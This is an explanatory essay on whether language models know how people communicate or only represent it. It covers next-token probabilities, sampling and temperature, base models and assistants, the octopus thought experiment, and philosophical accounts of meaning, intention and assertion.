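# Do language models know human communication? One correct reply or a distribution of plausible replies

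## What a language model produces, and what the dispute is about

A language model is a computer program that takes text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and other chat assistants run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers have fitted these numbers to an enormous body of mostly human writing, and the assistants' replies often read as though a person had written them. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a model knows how people communicate or only represents it.

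Suppose a friend sends the message "I didn't get the job", and of every hundred people who might receive it, fifty would reply with sympathy, thirty with a question, fifteen with advice and five with a joke. These invented figures correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. A list of possible replies with the probability of each is a distribution of replies. No reply in it is the single correct one. The hundred people differ in how well they know the friend and in their sense of humour, and most of their replies would seem normal.

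### From a message to a list of probabilities

A language model's output at first looks nothing like those four categories. It consists of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* gives the example of "undesired", which some models split into "und", "es" and "ired". It puts the number of different tokens in GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, at about fifty thousand.

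The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a chat model turns a question into a reply. The software around the network first joins the system prompt (instructions from the developer that the user does not see), the earlier turns of the conversation, and the new message into one text, with markers to show whose turn is whose. It splits this text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. Training has adjusted these numbers so that tokens with similar uses have similar lists. The lists pass through the layers of the network, and the last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary.

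A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example for the token that follows "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four tokens. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

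### From probabilities to one reply

A separate, much simpler procedure then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply. In the textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44, and once it is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the probability of the continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a whole reply is calculated the same way, by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens through the last one.

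The procedure could always take the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. The same text then leads to the same reply every time, and Jurafsky and Martin describe the results as generic and often repetitive. Most systems instead sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. If a model's probabilities matched the invented human ones, a thousand sampled replies to the friend would include roughly five hundred sympathetic ones and fifty jokes. Each user sees only one reply, and might call the model callous after getting a joke or kind after getting sympathy, though both replies came from the same distribution. To learn the distribution, one has to send the same message many times or read the probabilities directly.

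Sympathy can be worded in many ways, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that count as sympathy. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, use the same kind of sum to get from strings of words to the events the strings describe. Greedy decoding compares single tokens, so it can miss the likeliest kind of reply. Suppose that half of the sympathetic replies begin with "I'm" and half with "Oh", which gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.25, while every question begins with "What", at 0.30. Greedy decoding picks "What" and produces a question, although sympathy has a total probability of 0.50.

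Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. In the form that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives, one raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and then divides by the total so that the results again add up to one. (Dividing the scores by t before the softmax comes to the same thing.) At t = 1 nothing changes. At t = 0.5 the power is 2. The squares of the friend's four numbers are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.365, and division by that total gives the first column of figures here:

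| Kind of reply | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Question | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Advice | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Joke | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

At t = 0.1, the sympathetic reply has a probability of more than 99 per cent. Real systems apply temperature to each token rather than to whole replies, so the table shows only the direction of the effect. Temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature, so monotonous replies may come from a low setting rather than from anything the network learned.

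### Base models and assistants

A language model is first trained only to predict the next token in a large body of mostly human writing. The training program gives the network a passage, checks the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the network's numbers to raise that probability. It repeats this a vast number of times. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

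A base model continues text, and the continuation need not be a reply. Jurafsky and Martin give two examples of failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another instruction of the same type, about the theory of gravity. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it produced "The small dog crossed the road." Both are reasonable continuations of a document. After the friend's message, a base model might add the friend's own next sentence, such as "They went with someone internal", or carry on as if the line came from a novel.

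Getting a reply from a language model requires framing the prompt as a conversation. Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024) describes a hidden preamble that introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent, gives a couple of sample questions with answers, and stops where the agent's next line should start. The most likely continuation is then an answer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describe the same arrangement in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, the network is still predicting text, but the text is now that of a character called the Assistant.

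Developers today also change the network itself through post-training, which is further training on example answers and rewards that turns a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into three stages. The network learns first from instructions paired with suitable responses, then from pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one, and finally from tasks, such as mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check.

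Shanahan uses an imaginary politician, Boris Frump, to show how post-training can change a model's output. A base model completing "Boris Frump is a…" might give equal probability to a lavish compliment and a crude insult. After post-training with raters instructed to favour neutrality, the model answers "a well-known politician". Shanahan describes the distribution of such a model as "slightly skewed", but the change in his example looks larger than that, because a blander answer has replaced both of the original ones.

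### The two claims

Sceptics claim that a language model represents human communication but does not know it. On this view, the network contains a very detailed record of how words follow one another in human writing. Communicating also requires having something to convey and understanding who is listening.

eCampusOntario's *Do chatbots have language*, a chapter of an open textbook, has a homely version of the thought. A request for a mushroom recipe is more likely to bring up an omelette than cupcakes, because in the training text "mushroom" turns up more often near "eggs" and "cheese" than near "icing". The model does not "know" that mushroom cupcakes would be disgusting.

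The answer to the sceptic is that a model can give the range of replies that people would plausibly give, and that in conversation this is what it means to know. The friend's message has no single correct reply, so knowing how to respond to it means being able to come up with a reply that fits. If a model can do this across the whole range, it has everything that conversation requires.

Research supports parts of this answer. According to *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024), models should be tested for some practical uses against the full distribution of human responses, not a single correct answer. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models are models of intentional communication "in a specific, narrow sense", because predicting how a text continues can involve inferring things about whoever produced it. Neither point establishes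 the claim about knowing without a further premise about what knowing how to converse consists in.

### What "know", "plausible" and "the model" can mean

In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and then asks BOT, a question-answering program that runs on a language model. Both answer Burundi. Alice might say that both knew, and Shanahan asks whether "knew" means the same thing in both cases. Bob is aware that a person has asked him a question, wants to inform her, and could look up the answer. Shanahan allows that a network "encodes" or "stores" knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. He even entertains the idea that it knows which words usually follow which, but he denies that this is the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

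Unlike his question, however, the friend's message has no single right answer. Bob knows a fact, while defenders of the models mean an ability, knowing how to keep up a conversation. People can know how to comfort a friend without being able to state a single fact about comforting, so an argument that models lack factual knowledge may not apply to this ability at all. But Shanahan also says that BOT has no idea that a person is receiving its answers, and this objection would apply to comforting at least as much as to geography.

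"Represent" is also ambiguous. For Ruyant, a language model represents a class of "appropriate" pieces of writing that its makers have constructed. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), who give the sceptical side a mathematical form in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, use a stricter definition, under which a model's internal state represents what a speaker meant only if some procedure can recover the meaning from that state. A sceptic can therefore accept that a model represents a class of writing, as Ruyant says, and still doubt that its internal state represents what a speaker meant.

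The meaning of "plausible" shifts in a similar way. When eCampusOntario calls a chatbot's output "statistically plausible", it means that the words are likely given the training text. In the answer to the sceptic, a plausible reply is instead one that some person in that situation might well give, whether or not it is true, kind or wise. A sentence that continues the friend's message is plausible text but not a reply. The joke, with a probability of one in twenty, is a plausible reply even though it may well be unkind. Developers of assistants usually want the reply that raters score highest, and Wagner and Abend argue that a system built to return the best reply should assign different probabilities from one built to match a distribution.

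People use "the model" to mean the network alone, the whole product around the network, or the character whose words appear on the screen. Shanahan's strongest denials concern the network, and he is more guarded about the product. He finds no beliefs in a simple program like BOT, but thinks the word "belief" becomes a little less misleading once a system can consult outside sources and correct itself. BOT only exchanges text with its user, whereas the agents that Jurafsky and Martin describe can call search engines and other programs, so an argument about BOT does not automatically apply to them. Marks and colleagues think it may be fraught to ascribe beliefs or goals to the network, yet sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a story.

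Base models and assistants also need separate treatment, because post-training may remove the joke. The claim that "the model" covers the range of human replies could then be true of the base model but false of the assistant developers made from it. An assistant that never jokes unprompted might still joke on request, so its usual replies may not show everything it can produce.

Shanahan points out that a language model's distribution comes from the writing of an enormous population, and that it would be a mistake to expect an average person's replies from it. In the invented example, too, 0.50 and 0.05 are shares of a hundred people. If the friend wrote to Bob, Bob would send one reply, meant for this friend on this day, and he might be someone who never jokes. A model that reproduced the four shares exactly would match the way replies are spread over a crowd. The two sides disagree about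 whether that is anything like what Bob has when he knows what to say to his friend.

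## Knowing and representing: the argument that a model has only the form of communication

Bob might know what to say to his friend in four senses. He may know facts about communication, such as that people with bad news usually want sympathy before advice. A scholar of conversation could know this and still be bad at comforting people. Bob may also know how to converse, an ability he shows by doing it. He has a tacit mastery of rules, so he would never write "I sorry am", though he might struggle to state the rule it breaks. Finally, he knows conversation by acquaintance, because he has taken part in it. He has missed out on jobs, and friends have written to him when they did.

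A language model can list facts about comforting people, and its sentences are nearly always grammatical. Sceptics rarely dispute this, though they may refuse to call it knowledge. Most of the disagreement is about the ability to converse and about acquaintance. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) blames careless use of "understanding" and "meaning" for errors in the case against language models, and careless use of "know" could cause similar errors. If a model has never taken part in a conversation as people do, it lacks acquaintance, but it takes a further argument to show that it doesn't know how to converse.

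### What representing is, and whether it rules out knowing

A street map represents a town because a reader can use it to work out where things are, and because it can be wrong. By this standard, a language model represents how people write, since its probabilities correspond to how often one piece of text follows another and can be too high or too low. Cheng and Cotterell's strict definition is relevant to the separate question of whether the model also represents the writers, including their beliefs and aims.

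Representing something doesn't rule out knowing it. Bob's memory represents Burundi as south of Rwanda, and having that memory is part of how he knows it. An encyclopedia represents the same fact without knowing it. So anyone who claims that a model "only represents" communication has to argue for the "only". Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that chatbots have minds, call the step from "X" to "just an X" a fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A more careful sceptic could add that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to show this, and that anyone who leaves understanding off the list of things to explain has assumed the conclusion.

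The sceptic therefore has to name something that knowing requires and the model lacks.

### Bender and Koller's argument from form

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that the model lacks meaning. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker means to bring about in a hearer, and it concerns something outside language, such as an open window. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that people can use it to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*.

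Bender and Koller distinguish this from conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use the expression. "I didn't get the job" has one conventional meaning, but the friend might send it to ask for comfort or to explain why the holiday is off. Bob has to work out which she intends from the conventional meaning and what he knows about her and her situation. They borrow an example in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

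The argument then runs:

1. Meaning is the relation between expressions and communicative intents, and understanding is recovering the intent.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information for a learner to work out either the intents or the conventional meanings that go with it.
4. So a model with only this training does not learn meaning.

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) describes the argument as one in which systems that handle only form fail by definition. That seems a little unfair, because the definition of understanding leaves open whether a learner could acquire it from text. The claim that no learner could is a separate premise that needs its own support.

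Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the definition itself. They hold that meaning consists in the relations among concepts, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* On this view, someone who has mastered how "aunt" relates to "sister", "niece" and "uncle" can use the word meaningfully without ever having met an aunt, and a language model represents many relations of this kind. Bender and Koller's general objection to rival definitions is that they leave out the purpose of language, which is to convey intents. This objection has some force in conversation, where the relations among "job", "get" and "not" may determine the conventional meaning of the friend's message but not whether she wants comfort or is cancelling a holiday.

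The premise about training data is true of a base model that has seen only text, but much less clearly true of assistants. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from photographs, or from dialogues that come with signs of whether the words worked, such as the hearer's eye gaze. The preferences between replies that developers collect for post-training seem to be signs of this sort. According to Lederman and Mahowald, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) think this feedback is what allows a model's words to refer to things, because the raters hold the model to a standard of truth. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that it makes that much difference, since base models also produce seemingly meaningful text. Even if they are right, an argument about training on form alone doesn't apply directly to a system with other training.

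### The octopus

Bender and Koller support the claim that form is not enough with a story. A and B, who both speak fluent English, are stuck on separate desert islands. They type messages to each other using telegraphs and an underwater cable that earlier visitors left behind. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who cannot visit or see the islands, listens in on the cable. He starts with no English, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict with great accuracy how B will answer A. He notices that certain words turn up in similar places. But he has never seen the things the words stand for, so he couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if he were B.

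Bender and Koller accept that O could probably keep up the small talk that A and B mostly exchanged, because such talk has a mainly social function and only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but he remembers that B often answered messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon from them. O has nothing useful to send, which would have exposed him if the bear hadn't killed A first.

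Bender and Koller typed a plea like A's into GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

The bear example has proved a poor forecast of what text-trained systems would fail to do. Cappelen and Dever list travel plans, medical questions and computer code among the things ChatGPT now handles. O had also seen only two people's chat, whereas a model's training text can include many survival manuals. Bender and Koller say that the quantity of form makes no difference, because people keep coming up with new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But a learner that picks up general patterns doesn't need to store pairs. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan gives the sequence "brink, brank, brunk", then "spliffy, splaffy, spluffy", then "crick, crack". The most likely continuation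 is "cruck", which a model can produce without having stored that answer.

The small talk matters more to the dispute about conversation than the bear does. Bender and Koller concede that a learner with only form could give the kind of replies B gives to everyday messages. They deny that O would be communicating, because A alone makes sense of what O sends. Someone who thinks that knowing how to converse means producing fitting replies can accept the story as far as the catapult and say that O knew how to make small talk. The friend's message falls somewhere between small talk and the catapult. "I'm so sorry" would suit almost anyone who sent that message, but "Was that the one near your mum's?" would take knowledge of this particular friend.

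Cappelen and Dever have two replies to the octopus argument. First, they think it absurd to require that a speaker be able to pick out what a word refers to. The philosopher Saul Kripke gives the example of people who are completely wrong about who Gödel was but still refer to him when they use his name. Cappelen and Dever themselves have never visited the Tianzi mountains in China, yet they write about them. Second, they favour externalism, the theory that a word refers through historical and social links between its users and the thing, and a model's training text is full of words that have such links. This answers the objection about the row of objects, but it is a weaker answer to the one about communicative intent, since "coconut" in O's messages could refer to coconuts even if O had no idea what A wants to hear about her catapult.

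They also weigh the reactions of a few linguists and philosophers to "a weird little story" against the judgment of hundreds of millions of users that ChatGPT understands their questions. Bender and Koller had already pointed out that people grew attached to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, though they knew it was a program. A would also have said that O understood. If people would say that a system understands whether or not it does, their judgment is weak evidence that it understands, no matter how many people share it.

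### Whether intents leave traces in text

Bender and Koller add two narrower cases. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any sample inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that the tests are ridiculous, but they argue that the training data lacks what a model would need to do the tasks.

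They also admit that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that specify what output a given input should produce, so some of what the code does is written down in the code. They reply that the learner's developers would have to equip it to recognise unit tests. Ordinary writing also contains some explanations of what people mean. Novelists tell the reader what a character wanted when she spoke, and people in online arguments write "that's not what I meant". Such passages help to predict what comes next, so training on prediction alone pushes a network to use them, even if nobody has labelled them.

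Andreas made an early version of this reply in 2022. If Ana and Ben are exchanging messages and only Ana has heard that their meeting has moved from Monday to Tuesday, Ben's next message is more likely to mention Monday. A network that tracks what each of them believes will predict the exchange better than one that tracks only word frequency, so training favours tracking beliefs.

Training a model to predict text favors representing speakers' beliefs and aims only where no simpler method works as well, and simpler methods are common. Bender and Koller cite a study by Niven and Kao of BERT, an earlier Google model that had scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When Niven and Kao added copies of the test items with one part negated, BERT's score fell to chance, because it had been relying on cue words. The argument from prediction therefore shows how a model could come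 to represent speakers' beliefs and aims. To show that a particular model does, researchers have to look inside it and check whether they can read what Ben believes from its internal state, and whether altering that state changes the reply to match.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) draws on evidence from inside networks, though on a different question. It argues that systems trained on text, images or sound, and even recordings of neural signals, converge on a common semantic geometry, which roughly means that things close together in one arrangement are also close together in the others. It concludes that the statistics of text can encode "implicit grounding", a link to the world that nobody explicitly put there. If so, the case of the unconnected photographs looks less hopeless, because a program might in principle match words to pictures using only the shapes of the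 two arrangements. But a shared arrangement covers what words like "dog" and "coconut" are about in general. It can't show whether the friend is asking for comfort, because that depends on her and on the day.

### Which words follow which

Shanahan's objection is about truth. In *Talking about Large Language Models* he considers three prompts: one about the first person on the Moon, which a model completes with "Neil Armstrong"; "Twinkle, twinkle", which it completes with "little star"; and one about Frodo's return home, which it completes with "the Shire". To a reader, the first is a matter of history, the second is just the opening of a rhyme, and the third is a matter of fiction. The network gives a likely continuation in all three cases. The rhyme also supports his distinction between knowing which words follow which and knowing a fact. One can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle",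 but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

Many readers took Shanahan to be saying that a chatbot is only a next-word predictor. He rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). When he says that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" is not always the appropriate word for them where it would be for a person. He thinks the word applies most naturally in situations like someone walking over to a pot, looking inside and reporting whether it is full of water. A program that only exchanges text can't do that. Web access, vision and eventually a body each bring a system closer to such situations, so his doubts apply less to current assistants, many of which can already search the web or look at a picture.

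Comforting a friend involves checking the result, much as a cook looks in the pot. Bob can tell from his friend's answer whether his message helped, and if it didn't, he tries something else. A chatbot can also adjust to the friend's next message, but it gets only the text. Bob may know from her silence, or from her voice on the phone, that he has said the wrong thing.

Shanahan also gives sceptics a reason not to base their whole argument on how a model is trained. He imagines vast numbers of raters who start with a model that produces random tokens and shape it over geological time only by approving or disapproving of what it writes. Eventually it would match a model trained on text in the usual way. He concludes that, for questions about what a model can do, the finished product matters more than the process that produced it, whereas Bender and Koller argue from the process.

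### Language as something people do

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, make a more basic objection. They reject two assumptions behind large claims for language models: that there is a complete thing called "a language" for a model to capture, and that data can contain everything essential about it. Drawing on enactivism, a school of cognitive science that explains minds through the activity of living bodies, they describe language as something people do together, which they call "languaging". They compare it to a river, because water taken out in a bucket is no longer the river, however much one takes.

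They argue that languaging has three features which models lack. It is embodied, so when words fail, people can fall back on shared experience. It is participatory, because each remark is incomplete until someone else takes it up. They cite a finding that people in ordinary conversation ask for clarification every 84 seconds on average, and contrast this with how seldom chatbots ask. It is also precarious, because the speakers have something at stake and the exchange can always go wrong. Their main illustration is "algospeak", the substitute vocabulary that people invent to get past automatic moderation on social media. "Dead" becomes "unalive", and sex workers become "accountants". People do this because they badly want to talk about these subjects, and it works because others in the group have the experience to guess what the new word means.

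This is a strong case that models lack acquaintance. Nothing is at stake for ChatGPT in the friend's job search, and it has never waited for a phone call about a job. The case that models lack ability is weaker. Some of the evidence is about how often systems do something, such as ask for clarification, and developers could train an assistant to do that more often. Birhane and McGann's demonstration of a chatbot losing the thread of a conversation dates from April 2023. They would not accept better performance as an answer, though, because they hold that fluent text can never be evidence of linguistic agency. A reader who grants this has accepted that acquaintance is part of knowing how to converse, which the other side disputes.

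Birhane and McGann compare language models to aircraft, and say that studying an Airbus teaches us nothing important about how hummingbirds fly. The comparison is a good one, but an Airbus does fly, though in a different way. Bender and Koller's evidence about children has the same limit. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and toddlers pick up a new word from an adult who is paying attention to the same object as they are, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These findings show how people learn language, but there might be another way to learn it.

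### Library or librarian

A library can hold many letters of condolence without knowing how to write one. Several writers, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik, regard language models as a similar technology that passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call this view "bibliotechnism". The obvious problem with this view is that models write sentences that nobody has written before.

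Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view against this objection. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the same word on a photocopy of the page, even if the machine made the copy by accident. The copy has derivative meaning, which it gets through a causal chain from the original. If a program takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name to give "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is new and false but still meaningful, because both the name and the sentence structure come from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald argue that most new text from language models works like this on a larger scale. A model takes its words from human writing and combines them in a way that depends on that writing having been intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

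New names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts using the name. GPT-4 wrote that "Marion Starlight" played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably no one had ever used it for him, so the reference can't come from a causal chain of earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether it could come instead from the intentions of the raters, the developers, the user or the reader, and find a difficulty with each. They think the reader's intentions are the most promising of these for the library view.

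The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory of mind associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should therefore become somewhat more confident that language models have intentions. This conclusion is modest. Lederman and Mahowald point out that rabbits and spiders also have beliefs and desires, leave open whether models understand language at all, and call for much more work on how reliably models perform such tasks. The example still counts against the idea that a model is *only* a store of text, because a library doesn't coin a name and then use it consistently.

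### From answering to knowing

Cappelen and Dever go much further. They start from what they present as a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They then argue that whatever reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows things believes them. They add that answering is an action, that actions come with intentions, and that intentions come with goals. They conclude that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents. The section on communicating discusses whether a model's answers are really assertions.

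They argue from evidence and don't claim that answering questions is all there is to having a mind. Someone who finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife concludes that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility of an innocent explanation doesn't change that. They think the octopus is the same sort of bare possibility. They also deny that anyone needs to examine a network's internal workings first, since people learn about one another's minds without examining brains.

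The links are reasonable for people. An examiner infers from a student's correct answers that the student knows the subject, but would stop doing so after learning that the student had a copy of the answer sheet. The sceptic's central argument is that something similar has happened with language models, so the opening observation is not neutral between the two sides. The link from answers to knowledge also depends on the answers being correct. No reply to the friend is correct in the way that "Madrid" is a correct answer to a question about the capital of Spain, so to extend the argument to her message, Cappelen and Dever would have to say what takes the place of correctness.

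### What the know-how reading gains, and what it leaves unproved

The claim that a model knows how to converse, in the sense of having the ability, avoids many of these difficulties. It doesn't require the model to have beliefs about Burundi or to have lost out on a job. People already credit one another with this ability based on what they say, and researchers can test claims about abilities. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (Lenci, 2023) describes human language understanding as a general ability to produce and understand a potentially unlimited number of utterances and to master any possible communicative situation. Small talk alone wouldn't meet this demanding standard, so the test also includes the catapult and the bear.

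Producing the right range of replies to one message is much less than this. Suppose someone who can't read English has a box of a hundred cards, each with a different person's reply to "I didn't get the job". Whenever the message arrives, she draws a card at random and sends the reply on it. Over many draws, her replies match the human distribution, jokes included, but she has no idea how to comfort anyone. If the message changes to "I didn't get the job, thank God", her cards no longer provide suitable replies.

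A language model is far better placed than she is, because its probabilities change with every word of the message. Experiments can test how well they change in the right direction, and good results across many messages and kinds of situation would be real evidence of an ability. Those results would not show whether the model has any aim in replying, or whether it can find the reply that this friend needs, which may be one that few of the hundred people would have sent.

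## Communicating: intention, assertion and shared understanding

Suppose the friend gets the message "I'm so sorry, I know how much you wanted it" and feels a little better. If Bob wrote it, he comforted her, but if the woman who can't read English drew it from her box of cards, it would be odd to say that she comforted the friend, even though the friend felt the same relief. So communicating seems to take more than words that fit, and a model whose replies all fit might still not be communicating.

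Bonard explains in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* that biologists usually use "communication" in a broad sense, to mean an exchange of information in which both the sending and the receiving are designed for that purpose. Any chatbot that answers a question correctly has communicated in this sense. Philosophers of language usually require more, and many follow Paul Grice on what else is needed.

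### Grice on meaning something

In Bonard's retelling of one of Grice's examples, Ludo wants a detective to believe that Merel is a murderer, so he leaves Merel's handkerchief near the scene of the crime. The detective draws that conclusion, but Ludo hasn't told him anything, because he has hidden his intention. Now suppose the detective asks who did it, and Ludo looks him in the eye, takes out the handkerchief and throws it on the ground. Ludo doesn't speak, but this time he communicates, because he wants the detective to see what he is trying to get across.

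Grice's analysis of 1957 builds on contrasts like this one. A speaker means something by an utterance if she intends:

1. that the hearer form a certain belief or respond in some other way;
2. that the hearer recognise this intention;
3. that the hearer respond partly because of recognising it.

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton gives the example of someone who shouts "Fire!" in a crowded theatre to get people out. On Grice's account, a person who blurts out the same word because of a nervous tic means nothing by it, even if the audience leaves just as fast.

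The conditions apply to comforting someone as well as to telling them news. Bob intends his friend to feel less alone and to see that he is trying to help, and seeing this is part of what comforts her. This may be why a clumsy message from a friend can be more comforting than a graceful printed card.

Grice also thought that conversation is cooperative. Speakers expect each other to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, so they can mean more than they literally say. When Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party and Pauline answers "He forgot his wallet", Adrien infers that there is no beer, because otherwise her answer would be irrelevant. Bonard put this example to ChatGPT-3.5, which gave the right interpretation. He warns against concluding much from it, since the correct answer may have been luck.

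### The argument from missing intentions

A speech act is something people do by speaking, such as promising, warning or asking. To assert something is to put it forward as true. Testimony is assertion that other people rely on, as when a passenger believes a guard who tells her the train is late. If these acts require the kind of intentions Grice described and models have none, then a chatbot that produces "The capital of France is Paris" has asserted nothing, and nobody can rely on its output as testimony.

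Someone can say a sentence and understand it without asserting it. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give the example of a person who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. She knows what the sentence means, but she isn't telling anyone about Chad. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. On his view, a machine that could never choose to lie couldn't be sincere either.

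Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, sets out a related argument from convention. Driving on the left is a convention because drivers could do otherwise, whereas a heart follows no convention in pumping blood because it has no alternative. According to the argument, a program can only do what its programming dictates, so it follows no conventions and its words are meaningless. The argument seems weaker against current models than against older chatbots, whose answers programmers wrote by hand. A model that samples its tokens could easily have produced a different sentence, though not by choosing to.

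Mallory accepts that chatbot output is literally meaningless but denies that users are deluded. He thinks they are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks. Such games can teach people real facts. For example, someone who pretends that Italy is a boot and hears that Crotone is on its arch learns where Crotone is. Williams and Bayne object that, on Mallory's account, a chatbot is not deeply different from a pocket calculator, just a better prop for make-believe. His account does seem to leave out much of what chatbots can do.

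Butlin and Viebahn rely less on Grice in *AI assertion*. They require that an asserter's output have the function of describing things, and that the people the asserter deals with be able to sanction it. They think a base model fails the first requirement, because its output need only be probable, while some models with further training meet it. The second requirement is harder to meet. According to Williams and Bayne's summary, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. People can keep track of its reliability, and it responds to their complaints, but losing their trust isn't bad *for* the thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think it is bad for a chatbot.

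*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum essay about models as of 2025, also appeals to reputation. It argues that people who assert things should stake some reputation on them and be open to questions, and that nobody does either for a model's text. The objection about questions is unconvincing when a user is chatting with an assistant, because she can ask it for reasons and often gets good ones. It is much stronger if Bob pastes an assistant's condolences into his message, because his friend may ask what he meant by a phrase and he may have meant nothing by it.

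### Almotahari's argument from cooperation

Someone who thinks that models do communicate could treat all this as a dispute about words. They could accept that "assertion" requires beliefs and intentions, and call what a model does "quasi-assertion". If listeners gain knowledge from both in the same way, the difference in name hardly matters. Freiman and Miller (2020) give the example of an airport loudspeaker. If an employee's announcement over it is an assertion, they ask, why isn't the same announcement an assertion when a computer makes it? It has the same function, and passengers learn the same thing from it.

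Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies that the passengers do not learn it in the same way. He argues as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for the hearer.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that successful human assertions do.
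5. That ability requires the ability to cooperate.
6. So present-day models cannot assert.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give the hearer's conversational goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Almotahari imagines someone asking a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help. When the stranger starts to explain where he is going, the questioner interrupts to say that he was only curious and wishes him luck. This is rude, but Almotahari thinks it also shows conversational incompetence, because the question created an understanding that help would follow.

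An assistant that gives relevant and mostly true answers seems to have something like this disposition, so the claim that models are incapable of it needs support. Almotahari argues from ethics that a person who receives respect in a joint project owes it in return, and is otherwise "mooching". Bob owes his friend an apology or an explanation if he walks off while she is in the middle of a sentence, but he owes a chatbot nothing if he closes the browser tab while it is still answering. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for Bob, and no "quasi-respect" that plays the same role, because either would have obligated Bob.

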